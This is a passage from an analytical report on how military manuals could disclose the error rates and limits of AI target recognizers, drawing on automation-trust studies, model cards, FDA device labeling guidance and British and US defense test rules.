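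However, Bryant and Smith always put the block with the warning after the one without it. The volunteers might have discovered the delay for themselves in the second block, leaving the warning little to add. They might also have developed a habit of trusting the map that was hard to break. The sample was also small, and the volunteers varied enough that the warning could have reduced the share of friends they shot by up to roughly 10 percentage points. The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that describing a flaw is enough, but it doesn't prove that such descriptions are useless.

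*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested something closer to a general instruction to be careful. Participants managed uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. When their trust was inappropriate, some received a message to take their time and carefully check the information on the display. These messages did not improve how accurately participants used the advice.

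The researchers also varied the automation's transparency, or how much the display revealed about it. Greater transparency improved accuracy, sped up decisions and reduced participants' perceived workload. People seem to have benefited more from better information about the advice than from a reminder to look harder at what they already had. The instruction "Confirm every label through the sight" is more specific than "carefully check" because it gives the crew a second source to consult, so it might work better than the study's messages.

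None of these experiments told people where a learned recognizer fails, such as "it often misses boats that are towing something". The delayed map is the closest case, but its flaw was the same in every trial. A crew warned about towing would first have to notice that a boat was towing something, but could then check only that boat. Such a warning might therefore be more useful than the one about the map.

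### A page read weeks earlier

In the experiments on disclosed reliability, people received the information just before or during a task. Crews usually read a manual weeks before they need what is in it, and none of the experiments tested a delay like that.

The experiments also made the task easier in other ways. Du and colleagues held each detector's reliability constant for 50 trials, so the students never had to decide which figure applied. A crew would have to notice that it had started to rain, remember that rain matters and recall the figure for rain instead of the one for dusk. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a crew might not find out for days whether the vehicle it hit was a truck.

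A written limit would presumably be less effective than a number on a screen, because crews can forget it. But crews practice a manual's procedures until many become habits, instructors question them about its contents, and a "shall" in the text makes an action compulsory. By contrast, the students in Michigan had a short practice session, $10 and the chance of a bonus of up to $5. An action such as looking through the sight is also easier to rehearse than a percentage, so crews may not forget the two at the same rate.

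Experience on the job could also lead crews to discount a written limit. If trust depends on the first few recommendations of a mission, as Scielzo and Lin found, a crew might read that a recognizer is unreliable at dusk, see it label four boats correctly at dusk, and trust it with the fifth. Those four correct labels are weak evidence against the warning, because even a recognizer that is wrong 20 percent of the time gets four in a row right about 41 percent of the time.

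It is also unclear how well results from students apply to military crews. A few of the experiments with simulated aids used serving personnel. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition while wearing goggles that dimmed their view. Their rifles had an identification aid that worked 100 or 60 percent of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had significant effects. Live-fire trials are more realistic but difficult to run with enough people to compare several versions of a written notice.

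A simulator would make the comparison easier. An armed force could give one group of crews a page of error rates, a second group the instruction to confirm labels, and a third group both. Half of each group could read its material on the day of the test and the other half a month earlier. Each crew would then fly over an armored column, a civilian highway and a town in the rain, without a reminder of what it had read.

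The test would measure how much the crews' checking changed from one place to the next. A crew that checked more over the highway than over the column would have understood what the error rates meant for each place, while a crew that checked every label everywhere would have obeyed the instruction without using the rates. The Army already has much of the equipment for such a test. Wilson and colleagues used its standard drone simulator, which they modified to record the operators' keystrokes and present the same threats to everyone.

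## How do other documents state the limits of learned models?

An armed force would have to write a page of error rates before it could test one on its crews. Software developers have had a format for such pages since 2018, and American medical regulators have drafted detailed advice on what clinicians should read about a learned classifier. Both the format and the advice call for measured error rates, which the public rules for military manuals hardly mention. Defense ministries have also begun to use the developers' format, but mainly for people who test and buy software.

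### Model cards

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which formally appeared in 2019. They wanted people choosing between models to be able to compare how well each one works for different groups, as well as how accurate it is overall. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the card's nine sections. For an invented recognizer that finds patrol boats, they might contain:

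| Section | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, version 7, date of training |
| Intended use | Finding patrol boats from a helicopter by day |
| Factors | Range, sea state, background, type of boat |
| Metrics | Detection and false-declaration rates at a stated threshold |
| Evaluation data | The recordings that testers used |
| Training data | The recordings that developers used |
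| Quantitative analyses | The measured rates for each factor |
| Ethical considerations | Danger to fishing crews |
| Caveats and recommendations | No tests in snow |

According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), Mitchell and colleagues recommended breaking a model's results down by demographic group, by conditions relevant to the task, and by combinations of these. This helps because an overall score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a recognizer finds 95 percent of patrol boats on open water but only 45 percent in harbors. If nine-tenths of the boats in the test are on open water, its overall detection rate is 90 percent, which would mislead a crew flying over a harbor.

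Results for combinations could also reveal interactions, such as the one between rain and forest. But a card should run to only a page or two. Five factors with four levels each give 20 single conditions and 160 pairs, so the card's author has to choose which to report. Mitchell and colleagues wanted authors to explain their choices.

Model cards were meant for several kinds of reader, including developers, policymakers and regulators. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that such documentation may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model's output affects. A helicopter crew falls between these groups, since it acts on the output but does not build or approve the software.

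### How completely developers fill in the cards

Most evidence about model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) describes a manual inspection of cards there, in which 96 percent had no information on bias, risks and limitations, and 99 percent did not describe uses to avoid.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) gives a somewhat better impression of the 100 cards it covers. More than 90 percent included the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Many also mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth.

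The largest study is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026). An AI bill of materials is a structured record of a model's components and origins. Across 97,940 records generated from Hugging Face, coverage of model-card documentation averaged 19.5 percent, much lower than coverage of basic information about the model.

These studies used different samples and scoring, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But the two that looked at limitations separately both found them poorly covered. This makes sense, because developers already know a model's architecture but have to look for its failures before they can describe them.

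Many developers on Hugging Face give their models away and have no duty to document them. A navy, however, can require a complete model card in a contract and refuse delivery without one. The studies are therefore better evidence of what happens when documentation is voluntary than of what a defense contractor would deliver.

### What medical labeling should include

A radiologist who sees a box around a suspected tumor is in a similar position to a crew that sees a box around a suspected tank. Each has to decide what to do, and nothing on the screen shows what the software has missed. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the radiology software as a medical device, and its labeling rules cover instructions and user manuals as well as the label on the package.

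The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from January 2025, recommends that the labeling of a device that uses AI include:

- performance measures, all with confidence intervals
- performance for important subgroups, such as patients of different ages, different hospitals and different scanning equipment
- performance at each operating point, the medical equivalent of a threshold
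- the sources and size of the data used for development and testing
- all known limitations

The FDA says the last item can include limitations that aren't serious enough for a warning or precaution. In its example, the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. A doctor would benefit from knowing this when the software suggests that form as a diagnosis. Similarly, a crew would benefit from knowing that a recognizer was trained on very few examples of the launcher it has just declared. A military NOTE could include this even though it doesn't require any particular action.

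If users can change the operating point, the labeling should also explain how to tell which one is active. A crew would need the same information to know which row of an error table applied. The FDA also suggests showing important information on the device's screen when people need it. This fits the evidence that operators use likelihoods better when the display combines them with the raw information.

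The draft counts patients and caregivers as users if they interpret the device's results or make decisions based on them, even if somebody else operates it. By that definition, an artillery battery that fires at a tank reported by a drone crew would be a user of the drone's recognizer, and would need material written for it.

These are recommendations and would remain so in a final version, because FDA guidance generally doesn't create legal duties. The draft also treats model cards as optional, though it includes an example of one. The FDA has put the guidance on its "B-list" of documents to finalize, and MedTech Dive reported that Tarver, who directs the agency's device center, said the center still planned to issue a final version.

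The rule that a new version of a device needs a new unique identifier does have legal force, and the identifier must appear in the labeling if the device is subject to the identification rules. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a final guidance that lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, manufacturers can update the software without a new application for each change the plan covers. Similarly, approving a recognizer's tests in advance, instead of every new page of limits, could help a navy that retrains its software weekly.

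### Measures that clinicians use

The FDA's suggested measures include several that also apply to target recognizers. The values here are for the notional recognizer with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-declaration rate of 5 percent:

| Medical term | Meaning for a recognizer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Detection rate | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of non-targets it doesn't declare | 95% |
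| Positive predictive value | Share of declarations that are correct | 95% if half the vehicles are targets, 27% if 2% are |
| Positive likelihood ratio | Detection rate divided by false-declaration rate | 18 |

The likelihood ratio is attractive because it is a single number that stays the same as the base rate changes, provided the two underlying rates do. To use it, a reader multiplies the odds that an object is a target by the ratio:

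odds after a declaration = odds before × likelihood ratio

On the road where half the vehicles are targets, the odds that a vehicle is a target are 1 to 1 before a declaration, so they are 18 to 1 afterward, a probability of 95 percent. On the highway with 20 targets among 1,000 vehicles, the odds start at 1 to 49 and become 18 to 49, a probability of 27 percent.

Many doctors learn this calculation in medical school, and a hospital may know from its records how common a disease is among its patients. A crew has no such records for a highway and would find it difficult to work with odds during an attack, so printed results for a few typical mixes would suit it better.

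Confidence intervals show how much uncertainty a small test leaves. If a recognizer finds 900 of 1,000 patrol boats, its estimated detection rate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 88 to 92 percent. If it finds 18 of 20, the estimate is the same, but the interval runs from about 68 to 99 percent. Intervals matter most for subgroups, because dividing the results further leaves fewer trials in each group.

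### What public device documents disclose

Auditors have found large gaps in the summaries that the FDA publishes when it authorizes a device. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorized in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of their summaries gave complete sensitivity and specificity figures. Only 26 (15.5 percent) reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 16.7 percent reported a plan for future changes.

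Another audit, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that the demographics of study participants were not reported for 95.5 percent of devices, and an assessment of bias was not reported for 91.3 percent. Without the demographics, a radiologist reading a device's summary couldn't tell whether the software had been tested on patients like the one being scanned.

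Good test results also don't guarantee that a device helps anyone. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025, only 3 had been tested on patient outcomes, according to the review *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Similarly, a target recognizer could have excellent detection rates without anyone having tested whether crews make better decisions with it.

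These audits cover public documents, which may omit evidence that manufacturers gave the FDA or printed in a user manual. The devices authorized in 2024 also predate the draft guidance, so their summaries can't show whether manufacturers follow it. More disclosure might not be enough. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis that needs testing, that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give readers little to assess the device by.

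Outsiders can at least find these gaps because the summaries are public. If a classified manual left out a recognizer's performance at night, only people with access to the manual could notice the omission.

### The British directive

The United Kingdom's main directive on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It explicitly covers software that detects, recognizes and identifies objects for surveillance and reconnaissance. "Must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended practice, so the verbs show how firmly each kind of information has to reach each reader:

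| Information | Recipient | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The operating context the AI is designed for | Risk owners and operators | Must |
| Known vulnerabilities that remain after design | The risk owner | Must |
| Information that allows informed use of the model | Not specified | Must |
| Known errors and weaknesses, as part of that information | Not specified | Should |
| Understandable measures of uncertainty | Each group of stakeholders | Should |

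An operator must therefore learn where the recognizer is supposed to work, but might not learn how often it fails there. This gap matters because, as the directive acknowledges, AI can make errors even within its intended conditions. The ministry narrows the gap in two ways. When uncertainty is considerable, risk owners must explain the resulting risks to everyone involved in operating the system. Planners of user training should also consider what users need to know about the system's performance and limitations.

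JSP 936 doesn't require anyone to put these limits in a handbook or any other user publication. It defines software to include user manuals but doesn't specify what the manuals must contain. A project team could satisfy the rule on operating context with a page of text, a briefing or a training course.

The ministry relies partly on controls outside the text. Project teams must constrain the system's behavior, which may mean limiting where it operates, when it operates or what it does. For example, if engineers had tested a recognizer only over open water, they could make it stop declaring boats near a harbor. Somebody or something must also monitor whether the system is still within its approved conditions. These controls would leave a crew with less to remember, though no monitor can easily detect a target variant that nobody thought to include.

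The ministry has a template model card, but only for internal use. The second part of JSP 936, which contains guidance, isn't public either, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a tool developed with the ministry's scientists. Either document could include a request for error rates by condition. The published part of JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026, and the ministry does not appear to have released a new edition.

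### American test guidance

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), Manual 5000.101, requires the test strategy for an AI-enabled system to include model cards that describe the model's capabilities, limitations and performance. The manual took effect in December 2024, and the official list, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed it without changes in July 2026.

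Testers must also assess how well users can predict what the system will do, including outside its expected performance envelope, and whether users can recognize unexpected behavior. They must evaluate the instructions users receive too, so a test team could report that a crew's instructions omitted the recognizer's poor results in fog. But neither the manual nor Directive 3000.09 requires those instructions to state limits or prescribes a form for stating them.

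The test strategy must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the detection rate, and precision is the predictive value in the test. Anyone who copied these figures into a crew's manual would also have to copy the share of targets in the test data. Suppose a card gives a recall of 90 percent and a precision of 95 percent:

| Share of targets in the test | False-declaration rate these figures imply | Predictive value on a highway with 2% targets |
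|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 78% |

Two recognizers with identical figures on their cards could therefore perform very differently over the highway. A crew with only the two percentages can't tell which would perform better there, but a tester with access to the data can work it out.

Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, explain that the Department of Defense's instructions and manuals set out what is required, and its guidebooks supply the detail. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends model cards as a best practice. The development team writes the cards, and testers use them to find areas of risk.

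The guidebook also explains why a recognizer's limits are hard to pass on to operators. An aircraft's envelope has fairly simple boundaries, and engineers know from physics that performance can change abruptly near the speed of sound. For most learned models, no theory predicts where such changes will occur. A model can perform unacceptably in scattered regions throughout the conditions of interest, not only at the edges. The Department of Defense acknowledges that describing these regions concisely to operators and decision makers is a new challenge.

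For this reason, it expects most systems that use machine learning to need separate assessments of average and worst-case performance. A card that gives error rates by condition covers only average performance. A recognizer might identify 95 percent of trucks correctly in daylight but fail on almost every truck with a ladder on its roof. Testers would have to search for that failure deliberately, and a writer would have to describe it in words, because the daylight average would not show it.

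### What a manual could borrow

Whether an element would work in a manual depends on what its reader needs in order to use it:

| Element | What the reader needs | Best place |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and uses to avoid | Only the text | Tactics manual |
| Tested and untested conditions | A way to recognize them from the cockpit | Tactics manual or version page |
| Minor known limitations | A moment to read them | NOTE |
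| Version and active threshold | A display that shows both | Version page |
| Error rates by condition | Time, and an estimate of the mix of objects | Technical manual, with a short extract for crews |
| Confidence intervals and likelihood ratios | Statistical training | Technical manual |
| Description of the training data | Access to the data | Developers' and testers' records |

The section on uses to avoid would be the easiest part of a model card to borrow, since manuals already contain bans that crews can follow without doing any arithmetic. But 99 percent of the cards examined in *Model Hubs and Beyond* lacked that section, so a navy that copied its developers' cards into its manuals might find the most useful part missing.

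Training data, by contrast, are more useful to a tester than to a crew. A tester who doubts that a recognizer can handle a certain truck can search the data for pictures of it. A crew can't do that in flight, and a description such as "40,000 images from six sites" wouldn't help it decide whether to fire. But an engineer could list the variants missing from the data, and a crew could read that list before a mission.

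Confidence intervals are harder to fit into a manual, but the writer could print only the cautious end of the interval, much like the lower figure in the nuclear manuals' damage tables. For the recognizer that found 18 of 20 boats, the manual would give a detection rate of "at least 68 percent". Crews would lose some information about how good the recognizer probably is, but they could use the figure without statistical training.

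JSP 936 suggests giving different stakeholders different views of the same model. An engineer could get the full model card, a tactician the error rates for likely missions, and a crew a few sentences. Someone would have to be responsible for shortening the card, because choosing which of 160 pairs of conditions to mention depends partly on judging where the crew will fight. The development team that writes the card may not know where that will be, and the tactician who does may not know which pairs the testers measured well.

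## What would a manual entry for a learned recognizer say, and what would it leave out?

A tactician who has to shorten a recognizer's test results for crews could write a graded notice, a table of rates, or a rule that names something the crew can see and the action to take. The entry below illustrates all three forms for the notional recognizer from the earlier calculations. Suppose testers measured its 90 percent detection rate and 5 percent false-declaration rate in clear daylight. In dust they measured 60 and 15 percent, and they never had a chance to test it in snow.

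### The entry as a notice

A writer who followed the drafting rules for warnings might produce this:

> WARNING: In dust or snow, the recognizer can draw boxes around civilian vehicles and miss enemy vehicles. Before firing, use the sight to confirm every boxed vehicle. Before approaching, use the sight to search the unboxed vehicles. Otherwise, civilians or the crew may die.

The notice keeps the actions but omits all the numbers. It also treats dust and snow alike, although the testers know a lot about dust and nothing about snow. Thick dust may also block the sight that the crew is supposed to use.

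A more serious problem is that a crew warned about dust and snow may assume the boxes are dependable in good weather. Over a highway where 2 percent of the vehicles are targets, only 27 percent of the boxes are right on a clear day. Over an armored column where half the vehicles are targets, 80 percent are right even in dust. The notice would therefore make the crew more careful with the boxes over the column in dust than with the less reliable ones over the highway on a clear day. The writer could delete "In dust or snow", but then the crew would learn nothing about how conditions affect the boxes.

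### The entry as a table

| Condition | Detection rate | False-declaration rate | Correct boxes if half the vehicles are targets | Correct boxes if 2% are targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 5% | 95% | 27% |
| Dust | 60% | 15% | 80% | 7.5% |
| Snow | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown | Unknown |

The last two columns come from the base-rate formula. On a dusty highway with 20 targets among 1,000 vehicles, the recognizer would draw boxes around 12 of the targets and 147 of the other vehicles, so only 12 of its 159 boxes would contain targets.

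The crew has to estimate the base rate to use these columns, and may be tempted to interpolate between them. If 10 percent of the vehicles are targets on a clear day, linear interpolation predicts that 38 percent of the boxes are correct, but the real figure is 67 percent. The writer could forbid interpolation, as the nuclear manuals did, or add a column for 10 percent.

The table also understates the effect of dust over an armored column. The share of correct boxes falls only from 95 to 80 percent, but if the armored column has 500 targets among 1,000 vehicles, the number of targets without a box rises from 50 to 200. Almost a third of the unboxed vehicles would then be targets. A crew would need another column in the table to see this.

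The percentages also don't show how much testing produced them. Suppose the testers had only 60 targets and 60 other vehicles in dust, and the recognizer boxed 36 of the targets and 9 of the other vehicles. The actual false-declaration rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 27 percent. Even if the detection rate were exactly 60 percent, the share of boxes on the dusty highway that were correct could be anywhere from 4 to 15 percent. Printing "9 of 60" next to "15%" would take very little space and at least show an instructor how small the test was.

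Finally, the table doesn't include an action. A crew that finds "7.5%" in the right cell still has to decide whether to fire, look again or leave.

### The entry as a rule

> If dust hides a vehicle's wheels in the sight, the crew shall not fire at the vehicle until an observer outside the aircraft has identified it. If snow is falling or on the ground, the crew shall switch the recognizer off.

The tactician used numbers to write this rule so that the crew can follow it without them. The crew still has to be able to tell which condition it is in. Hidden wheels are a convenient cue because anyone can check them, but the testers may have recorded dust as visibility in meters. Somebody would have to find out whether the recognizer gets worse at about the point where the wheels disappear. If it gets worse earlier, crews will trust bad boxes in thin haze.

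A sensible rule can fail when people lose track of the mode a system is in. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a U.S. Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, describes a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire before somebody had taken a second look. Later, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a U.S. Navy F-18. According to Hawley, the officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush.

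The rule above also ignores the base rate, but a tactician could add it. Suppose a commander lets crews act on a box without confirming it only where at least nine boxes in ten are right. If p is the required share of correct boxes, rearranging the base-rate formula gives the number of targets there must be for each non-target:

targets per non-target = p / (1 − p) × F / D

In clear daylight this is 9 × 5/90, or one target for every two other vehicles, so at least a third of the vehicles would have to be targets. In dust it is 9 × 15/60, or nine targets for every four other vehicles, so at least about seven in ten would have to be targets. A crew can judge "more than a third" more easily than an exact percentage. But to judge it from the air, the crew would have to identify the vehicles, which is the recognizer's job. An intelligence briefing might give the proportion before takeoff. Otherwise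 a cruder rule would be safer, such as confirming every box whenever any civilian traffic is in view.

### What survives in each form

| Property of the limits | Notice | Table | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on conditions | Names two conditions, without rates | Kept for the conditions listed | Kept as cues the crew can see |
| Interaction between conditions | Lost | Lost without extra rows | Lost without extra cues |
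| Dependence on the base rate | Lost | Kept, if the crew can estimate it | Lost, unless the writer adds a cue about traffic |
| Uncertainty from limited tests | Lost | Lost, unless the writer adds the counts | Lost |
| Untested conditions | Snow looks the same as dust | Kept | Action kept, reason lost |
| Model version | Lost without a tag | Lost without a tag | Lost without a tag |

The rule is the best of the three for the cockpit, and the table is more useful for mission planning. There is some evidence for using them together. In a preregistered study, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) found that showing people how uncertain an AI system was did not improve their joint performance over showing only its recommendations. When the researchers added guidance on what people and the system could each do, participants were better at relying on themselves when they should, and overall performance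 improved somewhat.

Crews may not need the advice in front of them when they decide. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested plain-language rules about when to rely on AI systems, including one that finds traffic lights in pictures. Participants who learned the rules beforehand took 5.9 seconds per picture. When the screen also recommended when to rely on the system, participants took 7.6 seconds and were no more accurate. Learning the rules had no effect in a second task, answering test questions, where the AI was much better than the people. The approach may therefore work only where people and the AI each have something to contribute.

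### Version tags and expiry dates

The writer could put a line like this above any of the three forms:

> Version 3 only. Expires 30 June 2027, or when the unit moves to a new region. Source: test report 114.

The version tag matters because crews learn where a recognizer fails, and retraining can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed this with an online game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Players decided whether objects were defective, either by accepting an AI's answer or by paying to work it out. A correct answer from the AI earned 4 cents and a wrong one cost 16, so players had to learn which objects it got wrong. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. Players did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it introduced new ones, they scored lower than with the old, less accurate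 version, because they had to learn the AI's mistakes again.

Bansal and colleagues also propose a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one still gets right. Training one simple model for predicting hospital deaths on more data improved its overall performance, but the score was only 40 percent. A manual could print this figure beside the version number. A crew told that version 4 keeps 99 percent of version 3's correct answers could rely on its experience with version 3 much more than a crew told 70 percent.

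Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that two copies of a model can also become different if each site retrains its own. "Version 3" would therefore have to identify one exact set of weights. Hatherley discusses "update cards" that would tell users how performance and limitations had changed. But the cards would be impractical for a system that changed every other day, and reading them would add to users' mental load.

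Even a bare tag may help. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also reviews evidence that merely announcing an update helped to repair trust after failures. But users may not read the announcement. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023, it sent them a software update meant to keep drivers more attentive. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that drivers did not have to read the description of the update and could easily ignore the instructions.

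An expiry date covers changes in the world, such as new enemy vehicles or a new season, rather than changes in the software. A calendar date is crude, because moving to a new region can make the figures wrong overnight. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes the first deployment of Project Maven, the Pentagon's program to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. The new region had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals, so the team considered it important to refine the software within the first five days. An entry written before the deployment could have been wrong about both the place and the software version within a week.

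The writer also has to decide which parts of the entry expire. If the whole entry lapsed, crews would lose a warning about dust that might still be correct. It would be safer for only the permissions to lapse. Crews could then no longer act on unconfirmed boxes, but they would still have to take precautions in dust.

### "Not tested" and the test report

Without the snow row, a crew might assume that the recognizer works as well in snow as it usually does. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes the same mistake in nuclear safety reviews. Reviewers who routinely see an AI system's output can take the lack of a warning as evidence that there is no problem, even if the system couldn't have detected one. According to Bloomberg figures that Nordot relayed, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, but Maven's rate fell to 30 percent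 in snow. A crew that assumed the usual rate there would have expected about twice as many correct identifications as it got.

A condition marked "Not tested" may still be in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* distinguishes parts of the operating environment that the training data don't cover from parts that they cover but the model learned badly. A recognizer might therefore work well in snow even if nobody tested it there, or badly in conditions that its developers thought they had covered. The developers could tell an instructor whether the training data included snow, but the safest response for a crew is the same either way, so the cell should include it, for example "Not tested: switch the recognizer off".

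Such cells can cover only conditions that somebody thought to list. The table has a row for snow, but not for smoke, floods or trucks with ladders on their roofs. A final row for "any other condition" would help a little, but it would apply to almost every flight if crews took it literally.

A reference to the test report is easy to add, but it can't replace anything in a WARNING, and crews may not have access to the report. The reference is mainly for instructors and planners, who could look up whether the dust tests included trucks or how thick the dust was.

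### Recognizers that report their own competence

A crew would depend less on cues and tables if the recognizer could detect when it was likely to fail. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2019), announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) program to develop systems that could do this. At the time, autonomous systems couldn't give operators real-time feedback when changes in weather or lighting affected their competence. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* describes a plan for three years of research and one year of demonstrations. DARPA's *CAML* page now lists the program as complete.

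Working with MIT, the defense company BAE Systems developed software called MindfuL for the program. According to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*, the first release could detect when a system entered an environment it had not been trained for. In a later test, described in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) trained a network to judge how far a simulated car was from obstacles, using half of 80,000 computer-generated images that included rain, snow, dusk and night. Their software then learned which conditions affected the network's performance and identified more than 95 percent of them.

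The software also predicted how well the network would perform. Its predictions scored 80 percent when it had to summarize performance over a few broad combinations of conditions, and 99 percent when it could assess each measurement using all the detail it had learned. A manual's table also summarizes performance over a few broad conditions, so it probably loses accuracy in a similar way.

An operator could give the software a requirement, such as detecting 99 percent of obstacles in time to avoid them when it is sunny. If the network was unlikely to meet it, the software would suggest an alternative. This has the same form as a manual's rule, except that software checks the cue. But Planer and Sierchio used a simulator and weather covered by the network's training, so their results show little about real dust or an unfamiliar truck.

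A monitor that detects degraded images can do worse in real weather than on artificial damage. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that measures how far an image is from the clear images a detector normally handles. Its score is how often it rated a randomly chosen degraded image as worse than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing would score 50 percent. On images with severe artificial damage it scored 97 percent, while the best score based on the detectors' own confidence was about 78. On real road scenes, after training with artificial weather, its scores ranged from 97 percent for dense fog in one collection to 72 percent for heavy snow in another.

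Becker and colleagues intend the score as a warning that the image is abnormal, not as a prediction that the detector will fail. A detector can succeed on a blurred image and fail on a sharp one. The monitor might therefore replace the crew's check for dust, but it wouldn't help much with a new kind of truck on a clear day.

*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, by three of the same researchers, takes the monitor further. The monitor estimates a detector's balance of errors from a single image. Its average error was less than half that of a fixed estimate, though the fixed estimate was still better in 4 of 18 conditions. The researchers also used the monitor to choose thresholds meant to allow at most one false alarm per ten images. The average false alarm rate exceeded this limit in 10 of the 18 conditions until they calibrated the monitor with labeled images.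 It then stayed within the limit, but the researchers don't promise the same in new conditions.

A related test included combinations of image faults that were missing from the training data. On these, one version of the monitor had a lower average error than a lookup of stored results, mainly because it made fewer large mistakes. Such a monitor could help with combinations such as dust at dusk, which a short table would omit.

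However, the 18 conditions were artificially degraded copies of the same photographs, with the same people in them, so the experiment didn't test whether the monitor could follow a change in the base rate. A retrained detector would also need new measurements, and the monitor would need its own manual entry listing its version and the conditions it hasn't been tested in.

### Could trained crews supply the rest?

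Many squadrons have weapons instructors, experienced aviators who complete an advanced tactics course and then train the others. An instructor with the right clearance could read the test report, estimate the likely mix of vehicles for tomorrow's mission, and tell crews which figure to use. The instructor could also show them recordings of the recognizer's known mistakes, ask questions, and correct misunderstandings that a manual would leave uncorrected. Hawley similarly recommends that crews learn through experience when they can trust an automated system, and that their training include "tough cases."

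Training and doctrine also appear to shape how crews use automation. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the U.S. Navy's similar air defense system. The Army told Patriot crews to use automatic mode by default and trained them largely with drills, and the crews came to trust the system without question. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each track, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friends from enemies might be faulty. After the 2003 incidents, the Army began teaching crews how to check the system's identifications. A service could use the same methods to teach crews about a recognizer's weaknesses, and good instructors might help crews more than any improvement to the manual entry.

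But Hawley, who spent decades trying to improve the crews, is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this work. People are very poor at watching a system that is nearly always correct and stepping in at the right moment. Patriot training remained too short after 2003, and soldiers moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those in Iraq still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when crews faced situations they had not practiced.

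Training people to rely on their own judgment has risks too. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, under great stress, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a failure by people who had learned to be skeptical of the system. But the training manual they quote is from three years later, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned.

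Instructors would probably find a learned recognizer harder to explain than Patriot. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that systems like Patriot and Aegis follow fixed rules. An instructor can explain such rules to a class, but may know only that a learned recognizer failed on certain recordings.

Crews can't easily fill this gap by intuition. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) argues that people's ability to judge what other people can do doesn't carry over directly to autonomous systems. Experience can also mislead crews, because the first few boxes the recognizer draws in dust may happen to be right, and it draws no boxes around the targets it misses.

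Kahn and colleagues suggest that operators may need to requalify when a system changes. That would be reasonable if a new version came out every year, but not every week. An instructor could show crews the mistakes version 3 makes in dust, but would have no recordings of its mistakes in snow until somebody tested it there.
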